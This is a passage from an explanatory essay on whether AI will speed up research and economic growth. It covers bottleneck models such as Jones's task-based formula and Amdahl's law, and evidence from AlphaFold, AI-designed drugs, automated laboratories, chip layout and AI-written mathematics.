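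Land and other natural resources would slow this down, because machines cannot make more of them. With this limit, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by the share of income that goes to inputs that the economy cannot produce more of. Today those inputs are mainly workers, who receive about two-thirds of income, so TFP growth of 0.8% a year raises output per person by 1.2% a year. If machines replaced workers, leaving only natural resources with 5% of income, the same TFP growth would raise it by 16% a year.

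If AI automates only research, research effort in the idea production function grows with the economy's stock of machines. Whether growth then becomes explosive depends on the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which measures how much a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually raises technology. Growth explodes if the ratio is above one, because each advance makes the economy rich enough to pay for more than the extra research the next advance needs. If the ratio is below one, research eventually becomes too difficult for growth to keep accelerating.

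Bloom and colleagues' results imply a ratio of about one-third for the whole economy, which matches the elasticity of 0.3 that Erdil and Barnett take from them. At that ratio, automating research would raise long-run growth in technology only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. If the population grows at 1% a year, technology growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

The temporary boost could be far larger, because research effort could grow quickly before long-run limits mattered. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. The estimate depends on an uncertain figure for the brain's computing power, and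 software of that quality doesn't yet exist.

Some fields may also have a ratio above one. Trammell and Korinek give about five for semiconductors, assuming chip research gained nothing from advances in other industries, and more than one for AI software. In theory, automating research in these fields could produce explosive growth. Erdil and Barnett doubt this would happen with AI software, because better ideas may not be able to replace the computing power that AI research needs for experiments. Competition could also hold research back. If innovations came very quickly, each would earn profits only briefly before a better one replaced it, so firms would have less reason to pay for them.

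Fully automating production is also a much bigger change than automating research. Production includes nursing, plumbing and building robots, so the models compare the effects of two technologies that may arrive decades apart. Trammell and Korinek point out that automated research would speed up the invention of the machines needed to automate production. A boost to research that would have been temporary by itself could then have permanent effects.

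### Which jobs AI can do first

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate ordinary jobs before research, because they think research is less abstract than it looks. They took the 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged whether each needed only abstract reasoning (language, logic and mathematics, including writing and coding). Six did, including writing articles and applying for grants. The other eight included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. Only one of the five most important tasks needed abstract reasoning alone. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, then sorted the tasks of 12 common research jobs, and many of those tasks also required physical work or complicated computer use. They argue that an AI system that could do all this could already do most other jobs.

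Their test is narrower than it sounds. Planning and directing medical studies is one of the eight tasks they excluded, yet it is mostly desk work. They presumably excluded it because it requires long projects and working with other people, but AI that manages long projects could take it on without doing any lab work. Medical science is also a hard case for automation, since mathematicians and many AI researchers need no laboratory. Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues that compared 11 groups of jobs and found scientists and researchers the most exposed to language models, followed by technologists. But exposure means that a language model could help with a job's tasks, which is only weak evidence that it could replace the person.

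AI could also speed up research without doing a scientist's whole job. If it took over the six tasks, the scientist would have more time for the other eight, though how much this helps depends on which tasks are bottlenecks. Erdil and Barnett note that programming libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment have automated parts of research for years without dramatically speeding up science. This is good evidence that automating a few tasks has limited effects, but it may understate the benefit. Research problems were getting harder at the same time, so progress might have slowed without these tools.

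AI research could also be automated first because AI companies want it to be. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025), a collection of short essays, argues that every serious AI company is trying above all to automate the work of its own researchers. A company that makes its researchers faster can build its next model sooner, and it can record their work to train that model. According to the essays, coding agents were basically the only competent AI agents available in 2025. Other reasons to expect early automation are that AI researchers are expensive to employ, a failed experiment does far less harm than a failed surgery, and few regulations require a human to do the work.

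The essays offer opinions rather than measurements, but AI companies have since reported that AI writes much of their code. This counts against Erdil and Barnett's prediction for AI research. It is weaker evidence about biology or materials science, where experiments still require manual work. It also doesn't clearly distinguish research from ordinary work, because the same coding agents help banks and retailers maintain their websites.

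Economic statistics may not show in time whether AI will automate research before most other work. Erdil and Barnett predict that large waves of job losses will come before AI greatly speeds up science or growth. Trammell and Korinek note that if AI automates research first, the economy could look almost normal until shortly before it changed very fast. Steady growth therefore can't rule out that AI is about to transform research.

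### Facts and comparisons

Better evidence could settle several of these disagreements. Economists could measure more accurately how much research increases economic growth, including through the investment that follows from it. Data from AI companies could show whether adding more AI researchers keeps improving AI when computing power stays fixed. Over the next few years, it should become clear whether AI takes over research or office work first.

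Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts, because the two sides compare different things. Erdil and Barnett mostly compare the total output gained from automating all labour with that gained from automating research. Jones and Summers ask how much each dollar of research returns. Automating ordinary work could be worth more in total even if research returns more per dollar, just as a country's food is worth more in total than its vaccines, though another dollar may do more good if spent on vaccines.

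The comparison also depends heavily on how much people discount the future. On Jones and Summers' baseline, with a discount rate of 5% and without diminishing returns, 1% more research for one year brings benefits worth 0.36% of a year's GDP, while 1% more labour for one year adds about 0.6%. At a discount rate of 3%, the two are equal, and at lower rates research is worth more. Counting the benefits of longer lives would favour research further.

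Credit for growth is also hard to divide. If AI researchers invented robots that then did most of the world's work, Erdil and Barnett could attribute the growth to broad automation, and Amodei could attribute it to research. As with games, to understand the pace of technological progress it is more useful to ask how much later the robots would have arrived without the AI researchers.

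## How bottlenecks limit the speed-up within a research field

AI can make part of a research project much faster while the rest takes as long as before. Erdil and Barnett thought that six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks needed only abstract reasoning. If AI took over those six, new treatments would still have to wait for the other eight.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much faster a field would move when AI does some of the research. The speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how far good work on one task can make up for slow work on another. He concludes that the share is likely to matter much more than very high productivity at a few tasks. Even an infinitely capable AI would speed up a field only modestly if it could do just a minority of the work.

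### One slow step

Suppose a research project takes 12 months, with 4 months of computer analysis and 8 months of laboratory experiments. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the project takes 8.4 months. Even if AI makes the analysis instantaneous, the project takes 8 months, so faster analysis can make it at most 1.5 times as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out how little a computer gains when only part of a program runs faster.

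Amdahl's law combines the speeds of the parts by taking their harmonic mean, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. If two equally important tasks both have a speed of 1, their harmonic mean is 1. If one becomes infinitely fast, the reciprocals are 0 and 1, their average is 0.5, and the harmonic mean is 2. Benjamin Jones used this example in a talk, the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), to explain why perfect performance at half the tasks in cancer research might only double the pace of discovery.

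### Jones's model

The model treats research in a field as a large set of tasks, labelled j and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If r(j) is the output at task j, the pace of progress is:

$$\dot{Z} = \zeta Z^{\phi}\left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}$$

Z is the outcome researchers want to improve, such as survival with a particular cancer, and Ż is its improvement per year. The equation is a version of the idea production function, with Z in place of A, ζ in place of δ, and the bracketed term in place of research effort. Here λ is one, so doubling the output of every task doubles the pace of improvement.

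The bracket is an average of the outputs at all the tasks, and θ (theta) determines what kind of average it is. The lower θ is, the more the slowest tasks count:

| θ | Kind of average | Average of two tasks if one stays at 1 and the other becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | Infinite |
| 0 | Geometric mean | Infinite |
| −0.5 | Between geometric and harmonic | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 2 |
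| Minus infinity | The smallest value | 1 |

Jones assumes that θ is below zero. In his model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. The machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. The laboratory then divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

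This last step makes the model predict a larger speed-up than Amdahl's law alone. Suppose the laboratory in the example spends a third of its budget on analysis and two-thirds on experiments. Once the analysis is instantaneous and free, the project takes 8 months, and the laboratory has 50% more money for experiments. If that makes the experiments 1.5 times as fast, the project takes 5 months and 10 days. The total speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times.

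When θ is −1, all of Jones's upper limits follow from one formula:

$$\text{maximum speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s)^2}$$

Here s is the share of current research spending on tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive. For other negative values of θ, the exponent is 1 + 1/|θ| instead of 2.

### What infinitely capable AI could achieve

In US and international statistics, about two-thirds of R&D spending pays for labour. Jones mostly treats the remaining third as spending on machines. If all these machines became infinitely productive, s would be one-third and progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Finite improvements would bring most of this gain. Progress would be 1.7 times as fast with machines ten times as productive, and twice as fast with machines a hundred times as productive.

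But that third also includes spending on buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI covers only half of the machine tasks, s is one-sixth and the limit is 1.44. A speed-up of that size would still be valuable. If it applied to economic growth, a rate of 1.8% a year would rise to about 2.6%, and after 150 years people would be nearly 50 times as rich as today, instead of about 15 times.

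Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. The table shows the limits when θ is −1 and machines start with a third of the spending. The last column also assumes that people and machines each start with half of the tasks.

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Maximum speed-up | Machine improvement needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | Not possible |
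| 25% | 4 times | Not possible |
| 50% | 9 times | Not possible |
| 60% | 14 times | About 120 times |
| 80% | 56 times | About 11 times |
| 90% | 225 times | About 6 times |
| 100% | No limit | About 4 times |

Jones uses a tenfold speed-up as his threshold for "transformative AI", because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of 10 to 20. Setting the formula equal to ten gives an s of 68%. Machines already account for 33 percentage points of this, so AI must take over human tasks worth another 35 points, or 53% of the 67 points that people's tasks account for. If AI takes over a smaller share, greater intelligence cannot produce a tenfold speed-up. Amodei has imagined AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at many times human speed. Even this would not speed up a field tenfold if more than half of the field's human tasks required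 someone to be in a laboratory.

Above the threshold, wider automation greatly reduces how good the machines need to be. But it isn't enough by itself, because progress would be just 2.25 times as fast if machines took over every human task while keeping only their current advantage over people.

The table overstates the speed-up in one respect, because it assumes that microscopes and particle accelerators improve without limit along with AI. If half of current machine spending goes to things that AI cannot improve, automating 90% of human tasks speeds up progress at most 18-fold, rather than 225-fold. A tenfold speed-up then requires AI to automate 78% of human tasks.

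All these figures describe the pace immediately after AI improves. If research has diminishing returns, the growth rate later drifts back down.

### The evidence on theta

The maximum speed-up depends heavily on θ. If AI takes over half of the human tasks and becomes infinitely good at everything it does, the maximum is 27 when θ is −0.5, 9 when θ is −1, and 3 when θ is extremely low.

The main estimate of θ comes from a 2019 study of teams of scientists and inventors by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They compared the citations to a team's papers or patents with its members' individual records. They found that θ was below zero in hundreds of fields and about −1 in the median field, which means that a team's success depended more on its less-cited members than on its highly cited ones.

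This is reasonable evidence that research involves bottlenecks, but weak evidence about AI. The study varied the people on a team, and each person may do many tasks. A weak co-author can hold back a paper for reasons that have little to do with how well cheap computing could make up for slow experiments. A better test, as Jones proposes, would vary the quality of AI's work at each task and measure the effect on the whole project.

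He also draws on the history of research tools. Some statistical calculations that would take an economist a lifetime by hand now take a minute, yet economists don't seem to understand the economy thousands of times faster. Telescopes and microscopes let people see far more, but many problems in astronomy and medicine remain unsolved. These examples make a high θ hard to believe, but they don't show that it is exactly −1. Progress might have slowed without these tools, as it might have without those that Erdil and Barnett cite. Jones also admits that the pace of economics is hard to measure.

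Another sign of a low θ is that small mistakes do serious damage. A rocket missing 2% of its parts may never leave the ground, even though 98% is an excellent exam score. Where errors are this harmful, people have to check AI's work, and that checking limits the pace.

### From one field to the whole economy

Just as slow tasks can hold back a field, slow fields can hold back the economy after other fields speed up. Benjamin Jones calls this combination a double bottleneck. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) examines the economy-wide bottleneck. It calls the slow tasks weak links and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so if one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use only 0.3% more of it relative to the other. In Benjamin Jones's terms, θ would be about −2.3, a tighter bottleneck than the harmonic mean.

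With infinite productivity at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and everything else unchanged, output is multiplied by:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. Doing everything that software does now with infinite productivity would add about 2% to GDP if σ were 0.5, and just under 1% if it were 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, they calculate a gain of only 18%.

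The 18% figure doesn't include the work that displaced workers would do in new jobs. It is based on the assumption that cognitive work is half of all labour. If the people who did that work moved into the remaining human jobs and were equally good at them, the same equation would give a gain of nearly 50%. In practice, many would need years of retraining.

Trends in computer spending suggest that σ is low. Chips hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and businesses use computers for almost everything. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3% recently, because computing became cheaper faster than firms found new uses for it. Estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and these should overstate σ.

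The same process limits how long a boom in some fields can raise overall growth. Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year throughout an economy, then research speeds up tenfold in fields that account for half of spending. Productivity in those fields now grows by 20% a year, and overall growth jumps to 11%. But their products quickly become cheap, and people spend more of their income on everything else. If σ is 0.3 and workers can move freely between the two halves, overall growth falls to about 6% after ten years and below 4% after twenty. This effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, helps explain why US families spend far more on restaurant meals than on computers.

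Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which AI gradually automates both production and research. If automation continues as it has across US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without the acceleration. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and becomes explosive around 2060. A low σ therefore doesn't rule out explosive growth if machines eventually take over every task.

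These simulations rely on uncertain historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". They infer from its answers that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

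### Finding a way round

Good researchers often avoid a slow task by finding another way to get the same result. Before AlphaFold, biologists usually needed months or years of laboratory experiments to work out a protein's shape. In 2015, an economist listing the tasks AI could take over would probably have left this one out.

Jones and Tonetti allow for such discoveries by treating them as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor. In the equations, a new procedure makes someone or something more productive at tilling. A way round a bottleneck therefore fits the model, but it makes the model harder to use for forecasting, because the maximum speed-up depends on which tasks will stay slow, and researchers or AI might change which tasks those are.

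New tools also create new work for people. In comments on Benjamin Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points out that computing transformed important tasks in particle physics, while people continued to do a large share of the research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) makes a similar point about choosing questions. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still decide which one to invert. This is a fair description of past computers but a weaker argument about AI that can propose its own hypotheses.

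Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links. But some critics accept that weak links exist and expect them to disappear sooner. According to the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario has growth reaching 13% by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30% because they think automation will come earlier.

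Economists also have not settled on a value for θ. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson and co-authors in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The paper's own model of research uses a geometric mean, which puts no upper limit on the gain from better AI. Bazzichi and co-authors chose that form to study which ideas firms combine, so it isn't evidence against Ahmadpoor and Jones's estimate.

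### Spending more on research

Benjamin Jones's limits apply to a fixed budget. If AI more than doubled what each research dollar achieved, companies and governments would have good reason to spend more. Progress in his model is proportional to spending, so a field that AI had made 2.25 times as fast could reach a tenfold speed-up with about 4.4 times the budget. US research spending is now about 3.5% of GDP (Jones and Summers used 2.7%), so the same increase across all US research would bring it to about 16%. A rich country could afford even such an enormous increase.

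The calculation is probably too optimistic, because it sets λ in the idea production function to one, which means that extra projects never duplicate one another. If λ were 0.5, the original gain would shrink from 2.25 times to 1.5 times. A tenfold speed-up would then take 44 times the current budget, which is more than US GDP.

Jones also holds wages constant. If experienced experimenters are the bottleneck, laboratories with more money will partly bid against one another for the same people. Broad automation could help by making the economy rich enough to pay for more research and by freeing people to train for it. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that automating ordinary work would also speed up science.

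### Mathematics, software and drugs

The model allows the largest gains in fields where people and computers can do almost everything by thinking. Mathematics is one example, and programs such as Lean can check its proofs. If AI did 95% of the work and became infinitely good at it, while people mainly chose which problems matter, the formula would give a maximum speed-up of 400. The effect on technology could be far smaller, because someone still has to find a use for the new theorems, often in a field with bottlenecks of its own.

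Software is similar, as *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) explains using the four stages of research from Oettl's work with Agrawal and McHale. Programmers can test most software on a computer, so AI can go from a question to an idea, a design and a test thousands of times without waiting for anything physical. The maximum speed-up then depends on the small amount of work that humans still do. If deciding what to build and checking for errors take 20% of current spending and AI does the rest perfectly, the maximum is 25-fold, compared with 100-fold if they take 10%. Even a careful forecaster could easily get this share wrong by a factor of two.

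Bottlenecks limit the speed-up in chip design more than in software but less than in medicine. Oettl reports that AI can lay out a chip's circuits in hours instead of months. Engineers still have to choose what the chip should do and how to organise it, and factories still have to make it reliably.

In drug development, AI can screen billions of molecules, but clinical trials take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug, according to Oettl's figures. If trials account for two-thirds of the spending on new drugs, and AI makes everything before them instantaneous and free, the speed-up is limited to a factor of 2.25 when θ is −1. The limit falls to 1.5 if every candidate needs a fixed amount of testing, which may be closer to the truth. Companies would use the savings to run more trials at once, so more drugs would arrive each year, but each would take just as long to test.

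AI could help more by improving the choice of drugs to test. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so most trial spending goes to drugs that never reach patients. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, companies would need to test half as many candidates for each approved drug. The same budget would produce twice as many approved drugs, even if AI didn't speed up any step.

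## What AI has sped up in science and engineering so far

AI has greatly sped up some research tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, designing drug molecules and proving theorems. Its effect on practical results, such as new treatments and better chips, is mostly smaller, disputed or too recent to measure. One widely cited study reported large gains in new products but turned out to be unreliable.

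### Protein structures

AlphaFold 2 offers the clearest evidence, because Google DeepMind released it suddenly and it does one well-defined task, which is predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), finding one shape by experiment can cost $100,000 or more. Biologists had found about 130,000 shapes in five decades. In July 2021, DeepMind and a European laboratory put 365,000 predicted shapes online, and a year later they offered more than 200 million.

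Hill and Stein counted the structures that experimenters added to the Protein Data Bank, the main public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate barely changed after AlphaFold's release. Experimenters had good reasons to continue, since by one estimate AlphaFold misplaces about 10% of the amino acids whose positions it predicts with very high confidence. It also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape with a drug attached. Structural biologists may also prefer the work they trained for.

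AlphaFold did make some of these experiments easier. In X-ray crystallography, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from the resulting pattern. This is quicker if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, crystallographers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins that had no similar protein with a known structure than for those that did. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points, because they could start from a predicted structure instead.

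Hill and Stein compared two groups of proteins to see whether later research also sped up. Biologists had already solved the structures of about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database, so AlphaFold added little information about those. For the rest, it supplied a structure for the first time. After its release, papers on the unsolved proteins, excluding papers that report structures, rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on the solved ones. By 2024 the relative gain was 35% to 40%. If proteins with a fairly similar solved relative also count as solved, the average gain falls to between 7% and 17%.

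This shows that biologists shifted towards less-studied proteins, but not that biology as a whole sped up. If some of them dropped solved proteins to work on unsolved ones, the gap would widen even if the total number of papers stayed the same. Hill and Stein found no clear increase in early drug research that tests whether candidate molecules bind to the unsolved proteins, but their estimate is imprecise and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished.

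Comparisons between researchers give some larger numbers. *Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with other structural biologists. AlphaFold's users submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher but published only 2.5% more papers. The analysis matches researchers with similar earlier careers, but the most active laboratories may still have adopted AlphaFold first. That would explain how its users could submit so many more structures while the total number submitted stayed flat. The lab acknowledges support from Google DeepMind for the study but describes it as independent.

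Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. They estimate that high-confidence predictions for a protein's full structure raised the number of experimental structures deposited for it by 41%. The number of follow-up structures for proteins already in the archive rose by 64%, while the number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not rise.

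Deposits can grow 41% for some proteins relative to others while the total stays flat. Suppose two groups of proteins each received 100 deposits a year, and laboratories then moved 17 deposits from one group to the other. The groups would have 117 and 83, which is 41% more in one than in the other, and the total would still be 200. But a shift that large towards well-predicted proteins should have raised AlphaFold's average confidence in the proteins that experimenters choose, and Hill and Stein found that this average fell slightly. The two papers use different samples and adjustments, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

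Mohnen and Gans also found fewer structures with unfamiliar folds and more structures of known proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules. Drug designers can use these extra details. However, later AI systems will learn from the same archive, and they may improve least on the kinds of protein that experimenters now neglect.

### Medicines

AI can help find a target in the body for a drug, design a molecule that acts on it, or predict how the molecule will behave. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

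Rentosertib, a drug from Insilico Medicine, is probably the best example of AI speeding up early drug development. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to identify the target and design the molecule. Getting from target to optimised candidate took about 18 months instead of the usual four to five years, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026).

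Doctors then tested the drug on 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less (DonanımHaber, *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç*). The result is promising, but the trial was small and short. In July 2026, Insilico Medicine announced a larger trial, with 320 patients taking the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026).

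Human trials of rentosertib began in 2021 and cannot finish before the middle of 2027, so they will take several times as long as the discovery work. If AI cuts a 15-year project to 12 years, development is 1.25 times as fast. Saving three years would help patients, but it is far less than the reduction to months or weeks that Hassabis has suggested.

AI could also help by making fewer drugs fail in clinical trials. Phase I mostly tests safety and how the body handles the drug, Phase II looks for signs that it works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, another 2026 review, cites an early analysis in which 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I and about 40% passed Phase II. The Phase II figure is about the historical average.

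More recent data show the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years. That rate was substantially higher than the rate for other programmes at companies of the same kind and size, but Phase II success rates were about equal. Too few of these drugs have completed Phase III for a useful comparison.

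AI seems to be better at making well-behaved molecules than at identifying which biological targets matter in a disease. Part of the Phase I advantage may also come from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (2026) cites an objection by Bender and co-authors that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely. The size of the advantage also depends on the baseline. That review puts historical Phase I success at 40% to 65%, while the FDA's general guidance says about 70% of drugs move past Phase I. 75% is hardly an improvement on the FDA's figure, so Roland's comparison with similar companies is more informative than comparisons with history.

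If AI raises the success rate of drug candidates in Phase I trials from 50% to 75%, and success rates in later phases stay the same, each candidate entering trials would be 1.5 times as likely to become a medicine. The cost of each new medicine would fall by much less than a third, because Phase I is the cheapest phase and the expensive failures come later.

The drug industry as a whole has not sped up. Roland reports that overall success rates were unchanged from the year before and that total development time in 2025 matched its longest in a decade. Slow patient enrolment and longer gaps between trials were important causes of the long development time, and better molecule design does little about either.

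The first approval of an arguably AI-discovered drug may come soon. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib did better than an existing treatment in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*), and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. But whether AI discovered it is debatable, because the company Nimbus used physics-based simulation along with machine learning. Other candidates have failed, including one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Since most drugs that enter trials fail, one approval or one failure is weak evidence about AI.

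### Beginners in the laboratory

If experienced experimenters are the bottleneck in biology, AI could help by training more of them. The best test so far is in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a study mainly of whether language models make it easier to misuse biology. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both could search the internet, but only one could use language models. Participants then tried practical tasks that together resembled part of a virology project.

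Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without AI, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

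The trial is good evidence that chatbots did not turn beginners into competent experimenters within a few weeks, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit. It used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may teach better, particularly if they can see the work through a camera. Experienced scientists may get more from the same advice because they can tell when it is wrong.

### Materials and automated laboratories

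Materials researchers also have far more predictions than they can test. In 2023 DeepMind's program GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and classified about 380,000 of them as stable. Chemists still have to find out whether they can make a given crystal and whether it is useful. In 2024 the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's results and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful.

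Automated laboratories are meant to speed up the testing. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix and heat powders, then measure the product with X-rays. Software identifies what they have made and picks the next recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) first reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

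Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of its claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than in the predicted ones. The robots had worked quickly, but the software did not identify what they had made reliably enough.

Automation works better when success is easy to measure. In 2020, researchers at Boston University used a robot to 3D-print small plastic structures and crush them, looking for the toughest design. Software chose each new design based on the results so far, and it found tough designs with about a sixtieth of the experiments needed to search a fixed grid. A good engineer wouldn't search a grid, so the advantage over normal practice is probably much smaller than sixtyfold.

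These results don't show whether AI brings better materials to market sooner. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), seemed to answer this question. It described 1,018 scientists at a large US company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool to its research teams in random order. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company's product innovation rose by 17%.

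The paper received wide press coverage and praise from leading economists. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the research itself. MIT also asked the website hosting the paper to take it down. It did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy law.

The paper's figures should therefore not count as evidence, though people still repeat them. MIT's decision doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists, but it removes what had looked like the best measurement of how much speeding up a research task increases the number of products. Materials science has no good replacement.

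### Chip layout

Chip designers have to arrange large blocks of memory and logic so that the wires between them are short and uncrowded. Google's AlphaChip places one block at a time, gets a score for the finished layout, and learns from experience which placements work. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) reported that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those that took human experts months.

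Google says it has used AlphaChip to help design several generations of its TPUs, the processors on which it trains and runs AI models. According to figures Google published in 2024, AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks of a 2023 processor and 25 blocks of Trillium, the next year's processor. The wires in AlphaChip's Trillium layouts were on average 6.2% shorter than in layouts by Google's engineers.

Other chip researchers doubt that AlphaChip is better than existing software. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method on public designs. Commercial software generally did better, and so did simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and keeps mostly the good ones. Igor Markov of the chip-software company Synopsys also argued that Google's evidence was inadequate.

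Google replied in 2024 that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the essential step of training AlphaChip on other chips first. They had also used much less computing power than the original work. Google did not release a pre-trained version until that year, so outsiders could not easily have used one. Nature, which published the original paper, added a warning note to it in 2023 and removed the note a year later after a further review.

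Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is fairly good evidence that its layouts are competitive, since a bad layout in a mass-produced chip would be an expensive mistake. It doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, and outsiders can't check because TPU designs are secret. Layout is also a small part of making a chip. If layout took two months of a two-year project and AI made it instant, the project would finish about 8% sooner.

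### Mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased AI model. They cover 372 groups of related results, selected after OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

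Some of the claims would be major advances if correct. One manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Another claims progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers.

If most of the results are correct, AI has improved very quickly. Only a year earlier, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, then had to retract the claim. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found published solutions that the keeper of a list of open problems had missed.

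OpenAI also published computer-checkable proofs in Lean for about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People still have to check that each Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about, because a correct proof of a slightly different statement may be worthless. An OpenAI representative acknowledged that the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

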